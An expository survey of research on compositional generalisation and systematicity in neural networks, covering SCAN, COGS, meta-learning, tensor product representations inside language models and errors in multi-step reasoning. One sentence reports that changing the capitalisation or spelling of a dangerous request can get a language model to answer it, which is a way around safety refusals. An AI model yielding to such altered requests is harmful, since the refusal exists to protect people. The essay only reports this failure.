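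The second step assumes that the explanation must come from the mind's architecture. Queloz, drawing on the philosopher Gareth Evans, suggests that it may come from learning. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability to think of people as happy both times. Thoughts would then fall into families because of how people acquire and reuse such abilities, without any inner language of symbols. This does not explain why learning should always turn out that way.

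Symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity by themselves either. A grammar with one list of names for subjects and another for objects is still a symbol system, and it could allow "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Symbol systems explain systematicity only if the same class of phrases fills both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never treat the two positions differently in this respect, but the idea that the mind manipulates symbols does not by itself predict this.

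The fourth step depends on what networks can represent. Chater and Oaksford objected in an early reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, for instance by representing a role separately from whoever fills it. Griffiths and colleagues add that in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, information at one position in a text can direct the network's attention to another position, much as a computer looks things up in memory. So the 1988 picture of one unit or pattern per thought is out of date. But a network that can represent structure will not necessarily learn to do so.

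### SCAN and COGS

Two tests became standard for measuring whether networks can recombine what they know. Lake and Baroni (2023) used both in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They had published the first, SCAN, in 2018. In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK and "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In the ordinary version, the test commands come from the same distribution as the training commands. Other versions leave particular combinations out of the training data. In "add jump", the training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The test then combines "jump" with other words, in commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

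Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on SCAN from scratch. It made no mistakes on the ordinary test, but it got 99.27% of the "add jump" commands wrong. In two further versions of the test, which used combinations of known words held back from training, it failed on 51.13% of the commands with "around right" and 100% of those with "opposite right".

These failures resemble those of the classifiers that learned texture or position instead of shape. The training data fit the rule that "jump" means JUMP wherever it occurs, but they fit the rule that the one-word command "jump" means JUMP equally well. They even provide some evidence for the second rule, because every other verb occurs with "twice" and "jump" never does. English speakers would ignore that evidence because they have met thousands of verbs, but a network trained from scratch has no such experience. The result shows that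 the network lacked a useful inductive bias, but not whether it could acquire one.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, uses something closer to ordinary English. A network has to translate each sentence into a formula for its meaning. "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes

balloon(x₁) AND draw.theme(x₃, x₁) AND draw.agent(x₃, Emma)

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so x₁ is the balloon and x₃ the act of drawing. The formula means that there is a balloon, that it is the thing drawn and that Emma did the drawing. COGS tests 21 kinds of generalisation. Eighteen are lexical, which means they put a familiar word in a new place. A noun might appear in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and in the test as an object, much as John and the girl swap roles in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. The other three are structural and need new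 or more deeply nested sentence structures. Lake and Baroni's standard transformer got 0.12% of ordinary COGS sentences wrong and 6.08% of the lexical ones, a far milder failure than on SCAN.

### Giving a network practice

Lake and Baroni thought that a network might learn to recombine words if it had enough practice. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small languages instead of one. To compare networks with people, they invented a language with seven words. Four stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. The other three were instructions that applied to the words next to them.

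- "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" meant red red red.
- "Blicket" alternated the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green red green.
- "Kiki" swapped whatever stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one has to work out "wif blicket dax" first and then put blue in front, which gives blue green red green.

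Twenty-five people, recruited online, studied 14 examples and then answered 10 queries with the examples still on the screen. Their answers matched the rules exactly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. In 24.4% of their mistakes, they turned each word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were just another colour. These results leave out five people who failed attention checks and 13% of the remaining data, from stages in which a participant did not reproduce the study examples within three attempts. The 80.7% therefore describes people who had mostly learned the separate rules, and the average for everyone who tried would probably have been lower.

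The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It trained on 100,000 episodes. For each episode, a program made up a new language by pairing four words with colours at random and generating three rules of the same general type as "fep" and "kiki". The program then used the language to produce 14 study examples and 10 queries. The network received the study examples and a query as one string of symbols and had to produce the answer without seeing the rules. Since "dax" could be red in one episode and a rule in the next, memorising its meaning did not help. The network could reduce its loss only by getting the meanings from the study examples and combining them. It also had to reproduce the answers to the study examples.

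Lake and Baroni kept the language from the human experiment out of training, along with any version that differed only in its words and colours. They tested the network on it with the weights frozen, so the network had to learn the language in context. The most systematic run answered every query correctly when the researchers took the network's most probable answer. When they instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right overall and 77.8% on the longer outputs.

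Those two figures are close to the human ones, partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to match people. They gave it the correct answer as the target for only 80% of the queries, a share they chose to match human accuracy. For the other 20%, the target was a wrong answer of a kind that people gave. The network still made one human mistake more often than people did, turning each word into one circle in 56.3% of its errors.

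A comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer only on the 14 study examples, it answered none of the queries correctly in any of ten runs. It failed even though they used its loss on the test items to pick the best moment to stop training, an advantage no other model had.

Lake and Baroni also compared how well different models predicted people's actual answers, including the wrong ones. They used the log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for better predictions. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic model given the correct rules and the same human biases scored −357.2, so this experiment does not favour a network over a symbolic model as an account of what people do. The network did better on a second task, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without seeing any examples. It scored −693.1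 and the symbolic model scored −1,008.5, though Lake and Baroni had trained the network on other participants' guesses.

### Solved and unsolved parts of the benchmarks

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in the next. The network's error rate fell to 0.22% on "add jump", 0.04% on "around right" and 0.06% on "opposite right". On the 18 lexical kinds of generalisation in COGS, it was 0.87%. But the network got everything wrong on the version of SCAN that requires longer action sequences than it saw in training, and on the three structural kinds of generalisation in COGS.

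The shuffling gave the network a lot of help. In COGS, for instance, the researchers shuffled 406 common nouns among themselves and 103 proper nouns among themselves. This effectively built in the assumption that any common noun can be used the way any other can, which is a large part of what the lexical items test. Lake and Baroni reply that a learner could plausibly discover these classes from how words are distributed in text, but here the researchers supplied them.

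### The critics' case

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the 1988 challenge still stands. They examined the 200 invented languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Ignoring differences in words and colours, they found that 179 of the 200 had a combination of rules that also appeared in the training episodes. The network could therefore have memorised the common patterns and used the study examples only to match each word to its part. This objection does not fully apply to the language in the human experiment, because Lake and Baroni had excluded relabelled versions of it.

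Woydt and colleagues also reran the trained network ten times on each query. On its three worst languages, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries correctly. In the worst one, one word doubled whatever came before it and another tripled it, but the network kept treating the doubling word as if it tripled. In the only study example with the doubling word, a circle was tripled and then doubled, making six circles. If both words had meant "triple", there would have been nine, so the example ruled out the network's interpretation. The network had no procedure for checking its interpretation against the study examples.

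These are the three worst cases out of 200. The saved network also appears to be the version trained to make human-like mistakes in a fifth of its answers, so some errors in randomly drawn answers were to be expected. Neither point explains a score of 41%. Woydt and colleagues would accept consistent mistakes, because a systematic learner may learn the wrong rule but should then apply it everywhere. In another language, the network's answers to queries of the same form varied with the colour words in them, the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. However, this compares the network with an ideal reasoner, and the people in the 2023 experiment also fell short of that standard.

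### Does practice concede the point?

The 2023 result can be read as supporting Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the systematicity came from a training programme designed to produce it rather than from the architecture. The same transformer scored zero after ordinary training. Lake and Baroni also trained a version that saw the same kinds of study examples but only had to copy answers from them. It predicted people's answers not much better than a model that picked symbols at random (scores of −1,586.4 and −1,926.5).

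But Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that would make networks systematic, and they thought symbolic architecture was the only one known. Training that penalises every failure to recombine is another candidate. Woydt and colleagues think a learning method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict the 1988 argument. In their view, a single such network would not be enough, because the argument allowed that networks could implement symbol systems. So the dispute depends on how reliably the training produces systematic networks. Lake and Baroni's method can handle a query unlike the study examples, but they do not expect meta-learning alone to be enough if the episode as a whole is unlike those in training.

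Whether this counts against the network depends partly on how people become systematic. Lake and Baroni note that the ability to combine functions seems to change between infancy and preschool age, and that people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics or logic. Practice may therefore matter for people too, although children, unlike the network, don't train on 100,000 artificial languages, and Lake and Baroni don't present their procedure as a model of how children develop.

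Griffiths and colleagues think that the gap between networks and people is now smaller than ever. Large language models get no special training in recombining invented words, yet they write working programs and can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. Even in text generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure not found in the training data. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, though they still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object.

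Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is anecdotal, and Lake is one of them, so their paper is not an independent assessment of the 2023 work. They also report failures that look like gaps in a phrase book. For example, changing the capitalisation or spelling of a dangerous request can be enough to make a language model answer it. But they argue that neural networks should be compared with people as they are, and people also rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes when applying rules.

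Queloz agrees that the original challenge has lost much of its force and proposes a harder one, which is whether everything a model says forms a consistent and coherent whole. A model could understand every rearrangement of its words and still contradict itself from one answer to the next. Queloz treats this standard as an ideal to aim for, and human thought often falls short of it too.

### From words to pictures

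Practice in recombining also works outside language. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced words with coloured shapes on a 10-by-10 grid. In one episode, every object of a certain shape might rotate, every object of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and any object with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. The network saw 12 study examples, six with one change and six with two. It then had to draw the result for an object that all three changes applied to.

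Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 such episodes. They then tested it on sets of three changes that had never occurred together as the answer in training. For instance, the network might have practised moving, rotating and reflecting an object, and then have to move, rotate and extend one. It got every cell right in 78.26% of cases, and in 86.73% on average when they repeated the experiment with four different divisions of the data.

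The same group tested which study examples mattered. Accuracy fell to 75.27% without the single changes and to 21.01% without the pairs, though the second average is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the four divisions. A fully systematic learner that knew all three rules separately should be able to combine them, so the result suggests that the network depended on seeing part of the combination already assembled.

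General-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 got very few of the grids right: GPT-4o scored 0.99%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.66% and o3-mini, at its low reasoning setting, 0.53%. When the study examples instead showed the full three-way combination, o3-mini reached 64.04%, so handling grids in text form was not its only difficulty. These models are now old, and the comparison was uneven because the small network had practised on tens of thousands of episodes in which the answer always combined three changes, while the general models had only the 12 examples. A model with 8 billion weights, built for similar puzzles, improved from 0.70% to 78.20% after brief fine-tuning on the study examples from the test, which is further evidence that a small amount of the right practice can make a large difference.

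### Longer answers and deeper sentences

Recent work on the older tests shows the same division between new words in known patterns and new patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on the training data of several tests, then added RL. The model made eight attempts at each training item, and they scored each attempt by how many standard deviations it was above or below the group's average. If two of the eight were right, for example, a right attempt would get about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.

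The gains were modest. On COGS, Llama's score rose from 81.12% to 83.90% and Qwen's from 82.09% to 83.23%. On the version of SCAN with longer answers, Llama's score rose from 11.88% to 23.44% at best, and Qwen's from 18.41% to 22.68% at best. RL mainly improved the models' first answers. When the researchers let the models try many times, those without RL did about as well, which suggests that RL mostly taught the models to prefer correct answers they could already produce.

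A model can average 83% on COGS and still get every structural item wrong. If all 21 kinds have equal weight, a perfect score on the 18 lexical kinds and zero on the structural ones would average 85.7%. SLOG, a 2023 follow-up to COGS, concentrates on structure, including phrases nested up to 12 deep. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, cites scores of 40.6% for transformers and 70.8% for systems that also had grammatical knowledge built in. Wei points out that such scores do not separate what a system learned from what its designers gave it. The word classes in Lake and Baroni's training raise the same problem.

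Wei also argues that transformers cannot learn to handle nesting of unlimited depth. To find out that "either both true and it is not the case that false or false" is true, one starts with the innermost phrase and works outwards, so deeper nesting takes more successive steps. A transformer, however, has a fixed number of layers. In complexity theory, evaluating such sentences is at least as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, where the number of successive steps can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, where the number of steps is fixed.

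A chain of thought adds steps, which would be enough with suitable weights. But Wei relies on another theorem from 2026 that says transformers can learn to generalise to ever longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. If NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally assume, no pure transformer can learn the full ability from examples.

The theorem holds for a particular model of learning, with a finite alphabet and a standard way of encoding positions. It also concerns unlimited depth, so it does not rule out a transformer that is right on every sentence anyone will ever say. Wei notes that nesting in natural language rarely goes beyond five levels. People already struggle with three levels when the phrases sit inside one another, as in Rumelhart and McClelland's sentence about the man, the boy and the girl.

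## Symbolic structure found inside trained networks

Tests like SCAN and COGS check only a network's answers, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about how a mind represents its thoughts. Researchers can study an artificial network's representations directly because they can read every number inside it. A network represents a sentence as one or more vectors, which are lists of often thousands of numbers. Nothing in such a list looks like a subject or an object, but the list could still have parts that the network reuses in different sentences.

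### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents each word by a vector and a sentence by the sum of its words' vectors. If "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (2, 5) and "dogs" is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" is (6, 8), and so is "dogs chase cats". The sum records which words occurred but not who chased whom. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the problem of how a network, or a brain, ties each piece of information to the position or object it belongs to.

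The problem also arises with pictures. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square beside a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, did not reliably attach properties to the right objects. It adds that these studies mostly used simple linear tests, which could miss a more complicated form of binding.

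One solution is a separate vector for every word in every position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, that takes a million vectors. Nothing would make the two vectors for "cats" resemble each other, so what a network learned about "cats" as a subject would not help it with "cats" as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book has the same problem with whole sentences.

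### Multiplying words by positions

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better solution in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. He called the words fillers and their positions roles, and gave each one a vector. The tensor product, written f ⊗ r, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to produce a grid. Adding up the grids for all the words gives a tensor product representation of the sentence.

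This example leaves out the verb for now and represents "cats" as (1, 2), "dogs" as (3, 1), the subject role as (1, 0) and the object role as (1, 1). Each pair of numbers below is one row of a grid.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ⊗ its role | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object ⊗ its role | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

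The sums now differ. Their first columns are the same, 4 and 3, because in this example the first column is just "cats" plus "dogs". The second column shows which word is the object.

To read a word back out, one needs a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the wanted role and 0 when multiplied by the other. For the subject, that vector is (1, −1), which subtracts the second column from the first. In "cats chase dogs" this gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for "cats". In "dogs chase cats" it gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". For the object, the vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second column.

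Smolensky pointed out that this works exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so including the verb would require at least three numbers per role. When there are more roles than numbers per role, the words gradually begin to interfere with one another.

To compare such grids with the vectors in a real network, researchers use a more general formula:

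sentence vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sum runs over all the words. W is a table of weights that turns the grid into a vector of the right length and may stretch or rotate it, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. After this step, the subject may not correspond to any single number in the vector, but the words can still be recovered if W has not discarded the information. The formula uses the same vector for "cats" in every sentence about cats, so it also gives a vector for a combination of words that nobody has used before.

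In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued against Smolensky's system. According to Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, their argument relied on Fodor's natural-law requirement, which a designer's decision to use tensor products does not meet. Hadley doubted that any other network of the time would do better if the argument was right. The objection would not apply in the same way if ordinary networks developed this structure through training, without anyone building it in.

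### Replacing a network's own encodings

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, report finding symbolic structure inside trained networks. Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow with a small network that reverses lists of letters. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns "Q M Z" into a single vector, and the second half, the decoder, uses that vector to write "Z M Q".

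The researchers recorded the encoder's vectors for many lists. They then adjusted the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output was as close as possible to the recorded vectors. Finally, they removed the encoder, gave the formula's vectors to the unchanged decoder and counted how often it wrote the whole answer correctly.

They had to guess what the roles were. When each role was a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time for all ten copies of the network. It did poorly when the role was the position counted from the left, or when every letter had the same role, which discards the order. Defining roles by the neighbouring letters also worked less well, even though that scheme had 729 roles and the best one had only 21, so the good fit did not come just from having more numbers to adjust.

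The method also worked for three other network designs and two other tasks, with the lowest average at 97.3%. As a check, the researchers also trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. This time the formula that ignored order fitted well.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They used the vector for the full stop that ends a sentence, the first point at which these models have processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network made no mistakes, whether the vectors came from the model or from the formula. With suitable roles, the formula also worked well for lists of nouns and for longer sentences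 with varied grammar.

The formula does not reproduce everything in these vectors. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted it to simple sentences in three language models. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors, compared with more than 90% in models built specifically to represent sentences. Another problem is that the separate network used to reconstruct the sentences might use information that the language model ignores.

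McCoy's group therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. GPT-OSS had to work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from two premises, predict the output of short Python programs, and turn sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. At every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the part of the problem that varied with vectors computed from the formula, then let the model answer. In the best version of the formula, each word's vector also contained all the earlier words, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". Accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on all six tasks.

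The researchers chose the roles, so the results do not establish exactly which ones GPT-OSS uses. For example, a formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. A short conventional program could solve each of the tasks, so the results may not carry over to looser uses of language.

### Moving a word by changing the numbers

If a sentence's vector is a sum, it should be possible to subtract a word in one role and add it back in another. McCoy and colleagues tested this on the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the formula's vectors for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added those for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

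In the tense-changing task, such edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Swapping two numbers in a sum worked 97.8% of the time, and moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95.0%. Other edits left the roles alone and changed a filler. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across all 31 kinds of edit, to roles and fillers, the average accuracy was 90.3%.

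An edit might work just by changing a word's place in the sequence, without changing its grammatical role. To check this, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which the same move along the sequence had different grammatical effects:

- In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place makes it describe the object.
- In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object into the phrase after it.

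If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, such mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, they worked between 0% and 61% of the time. The edits therefore seem to change mainly grammatical roles, but also word order to some extent.

The information about structure was also spread beyond each word's own vectors. Changing only the edited word's vectors was usually almost enough to replace it with another, but worked much less well for moving a word to a new role.

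### Pairs left out of the fit

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit well even if the network has a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role, because the formula can store all those vectors. McCoy's group tested for this by leaving some pairs out of the fitting. In the letter experiments, for example, the lists used for fitting never had C in third place. The researchers then used the formula to compute the vectors of lists that did.

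If the network encoded every pair separately, the formula could not predict the missing vectors. The best strategy would be to place the familiar letters and guess the order of the rest, which would be right one time in n! for n left-out pairs. That is 50% for two pairs, 17% for three and less than 1% for five.

The formula beat this baseline for almost every network. In the trials used to tune the method, it scored 86% to 90% with five left-out pairs on three language models. On GPT-OSS, with two left-out pairs, it scored 94% for logic and essentially 100% for code and the three language tasks. It scored only 43% for arithmetic, which is below the baseline, and the main test also found no clear evidence of reusable parts for arithmetic.

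The method also needed a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than necessary. Without it, the score on those three language models was 0%. But the test itself seems sound. The researchers built two encoders to check it, and the formula handled left-out pairs well for the one that used tensor products but failed completely for the one that used a random vector for each pair.

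These pairs were new to the formula but not to GPT-OSS, whose training data would have included many sentences with a common noun such as "doctor" as the subject. The result therefore shows that the model encodes familiar pairs in a regular way, but not that it would correctly encode a pair it had never seen. McCoy and colleagues say that they did not design the test to measure that.

### Why structure may not bring generalisation

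A network has compositional representations if it builds its internal vectors from reusable parts in a regular way. Compositional generalisation is judged only by the network's answers. McCoy and colleagues are puzzled that networks with compositional representations often fail to generalise compositionally. Their example comes from *COGS* (2020), where networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Children as young as 20 months can use a noun in a new role.

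They explain this by suggesting that the structure may form only for combinations that occurred in training. They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors became famous because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Later researchers questioned how well such sums work, but the thought experiment assumes that they work.

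Suppose "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 4) and "king" is (6, 0). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" puts "queen" at (6, 4). But word2vec is a lookup table, and only training gives related words related vectors. If the training text never contained "queen", its vector would stay at its random starting value, perhaps (−2, 3), however regular the other words' vectors were.

McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this holds for more complex networks. It may not, because a transformer starts with the same vector for "hedgehog" wherever the word occurs and processes it with the same weights. Some of what it learned about "hedgehog" as a subject could therefore carry over to "hedgehog" as an object. How much generalisation there is to explain also depends on the test. Lake and Baroni's ordinary transformer did well on the COGS items with familiar words in new places but failed almost completely on "jump"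 in SCAN.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gives another reason why networks can fail on new combinations. Even when a network's inputs already separated the relevant factors cleanly, it often failed, because its later layers had memorised the training examples and blended them.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to leave pairs out of the network's own training. *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization* (2019) shows how to do this on a small scale. Its 10 words and 3 roles, which could appear in any order, gave 6,000 possible examples. Leaving out the 600 with one chosen word in one chosen role left 5,400 for training.

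One could then fit the tensor product formula to the combinations the network had seen and use it to predict the vector for the missing pair. If the network's actual vector differed from the prediction, and replacing it with the predicted one corrected the answer, that would support McCoy's explanation. If the vectors matched but the answer was still wrong, the problem would be in the later layers.

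Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran a test close to this one. They trained networks from scratch to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. After the example "dax wif wif", for instance, the correct continuation of "lug fep" is "fep". In one version, half the words appeared only as A during training and half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks trained with 100 words failed the reversed test, but those with much larger vocabularies passed it. A simple network without the transformer's attention mechanism showed the same effect of vocabulary size.

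They also looked for a reusable representation of the roles, this time without restricting any word to one role. They changed a network's vectors from the average for one pattern to the average for the other, and checked whether its answer changed to match. Soon after the network had learned the task, this worked 5% of the time with 100 words and almost always with 500 or more. So at least on this simple task, networks can learn to handle pairs that were not in their training data, if the training is varied enough. McCoy's explanation may apply mainly to networks with narrow training.

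*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports a similar result with COGS. In training, prepositional phrases such as "on the table" followed only objects, but in the test they followed subjects. Adding another kind of phrase to both subjects and objects in the training data gave an average accuracy of 32.0%, though this varied greatly between runs. Adding it only to subjects gave 0.2%. Networks may need evidence that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase, whereas a grammar with a single list of names for both positions has this built in.

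Some evidence also links better-organised representations to better generalisation. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measured how far a network's vectors for whole expressions departed from a regular combination of the vectors for their parts. In experiments that added noise to the training data, this measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. But the noise could have damaged both the representations and the later processing, so this result does not rule out the rival explanation.

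### Implementing, eliminating or approximating symbols

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on what symbolic structure in networks would mean:

- **Implementation.** A network can do what a symbol system does only by containing one. This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.
- **Elimination.** Symbols are at best a rough description of what networks do, and a good theory of the mind can do without them.
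- **Approximation.** Networks come closer to symbol systems in some limit, perhaps with more training or greater size, but never quite become them. Smolensky called this limitivism, and McCoy's group favours it.

The editing experiments are evidence against elimination, because changing the proposed symbols changed the model's answers in the predicted way. But many who doubt that the mind is built on symbols would not be surprised by this result. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of symbol systems. On this view, a mind acquires symbols, so finding them in a trained network does not show that the mind started with them.

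As evidence that the network approximates symbolic structure rather than implementing it exactly, McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits worked only 90.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the failures might come from errors in the formula or a wrong guess about the roles. A more interesting result comes from the network trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors, which got 71% right at the middle layer. When it received the formula's vectors instead, it got 96% right, although it had never trained on them. The researchers infer that GPT-OSS's own vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that the formula makes exact. Alternatively, the model's vectors may also contain other information, such as what it needs to predict the next word, which the formula removes.

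Language models also seem to retrieve information less tidily than a symbol system would. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how they answer questions such as "Who filled a cup with beer?" after reading about several people. The models combined three signals, where a conventional program would need only one: the answer's place in the list, the word paired with it and a direct pointer to the answer itself.

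A symbol system also needs rules that operate on its symbols. McCoy and colleagues describe how networks represent structured information, but not how they produce those representations or what later layers do with them, so it is hard to tell whether a network follows the rules exactly or only approximately. They also caution that the structure might not arise without training data from people who already use symbols, and that language models receive orders of magnitude more language than children do. Children may therefore need a built-in tendency towards symbols, even if networks can learn them without one.

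## Reasoning in several steps on unfamiliar combinations

Many problems take several steps, each using the result of the one before. A language model may be able to carry out every step without having seen the steps in that order, or so many in a row, during training. Using known steps in a new order requires compositional generalisation, while producing a solution longer than any in training requires length generalisation. A chain of thought, in which the model writes down its intermediate results, helps researchers study both by letting them see where the model went wrong.

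### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step does not affect the chance of a mistake at the next. Its chance of finishing a 10-step problem without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and for a 100-step problem it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The model fails more often on the longer problem because it has more steps to get wrong, even though none of them is new to it. A person adding up a long column of figures is more likely to make a mistake for the same reason.

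Small improvements in reliability therefore have large effects. At 99.9% reliability per step, the model completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. A model that errs in 1% of steps can also reach 99.9% by checking its work, if it notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes.

A low score on long problems is thus weak evidence that a model cannot generalise. It helps to compare that score with the one predicted from the model's accuracy on short, familiar problems. If the two are close, the model is merely unreliable. If the real score is far lower, either the later steps are harder or the model has trouble with the combination itself.

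This arithmetic bears on a dispute from 2025. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary, found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain complexity. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would write the whole list correctly only 36% of the time. To get the whole list right 90% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 9,700 moves. Critics replied that the study made models list every move, so it partly measured how long an answer they could write, and that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

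In 2024, several of the same researchers found that models did worse on school arithmetic problems after small changes, such as the addition of an irrelevant remark. Compounding error can't explain much of the decline, because the problems take only a few steps. The models more likely took a shortcut in reading the questions, though critics argued that some of the drops were no larger than chance would produce.

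Both studies tested models that are now out of date, but the problem remains. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that models can now solve tasks beyond human ability but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

### A network that knows two operations

Zhao and colleagues avoided long chains by using problems with only two steps. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem named two operations, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. For a letter change followed by a shift, it should turn APPL into NCCY and then into CCYN.

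The researchers trained small language models on these problems from scratch. On pairs of operations from the training data, the models wrote the whole solution correctly 100% of the time. When both operations had appeared in training but never as a pair, they did so 0.01% of the time. When one or both operations were new, the score was 0%.

Compounding error cannot explain a success rate of 0.01%. Two independent, equally reliable steps would produce that rate only if each succeeded 1% of the time, and the same steps never failed on familiar pairs.

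In one experiment, the training data included all but one of the four possible pairs, a shift followed by another shift. On that pair, the models' written work had the correct intermediate string every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copied the most similar solution they had seen. In training, a letter change had always followed an opening shift, so the models could lower their loss on those problems without reading the second instruction.

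Even the 0.01% was luck, because a few strings give the same result under either operation. ANAN, for example, becomes NANA whichever one is applied. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%. Models trained only on a letter change followed by a shift, and then tested on the reverse order, also succeeded by luck. They always gave the right answer despite writing the wrong intermediate string every time, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers paired the shift with a reversal of the string, where order does matter, the answers were wrong too.

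The models also struggled with new string lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. However, models generally learned a new combination quickly when it made up about one in 6,700 of the examples used for fine-tuning.

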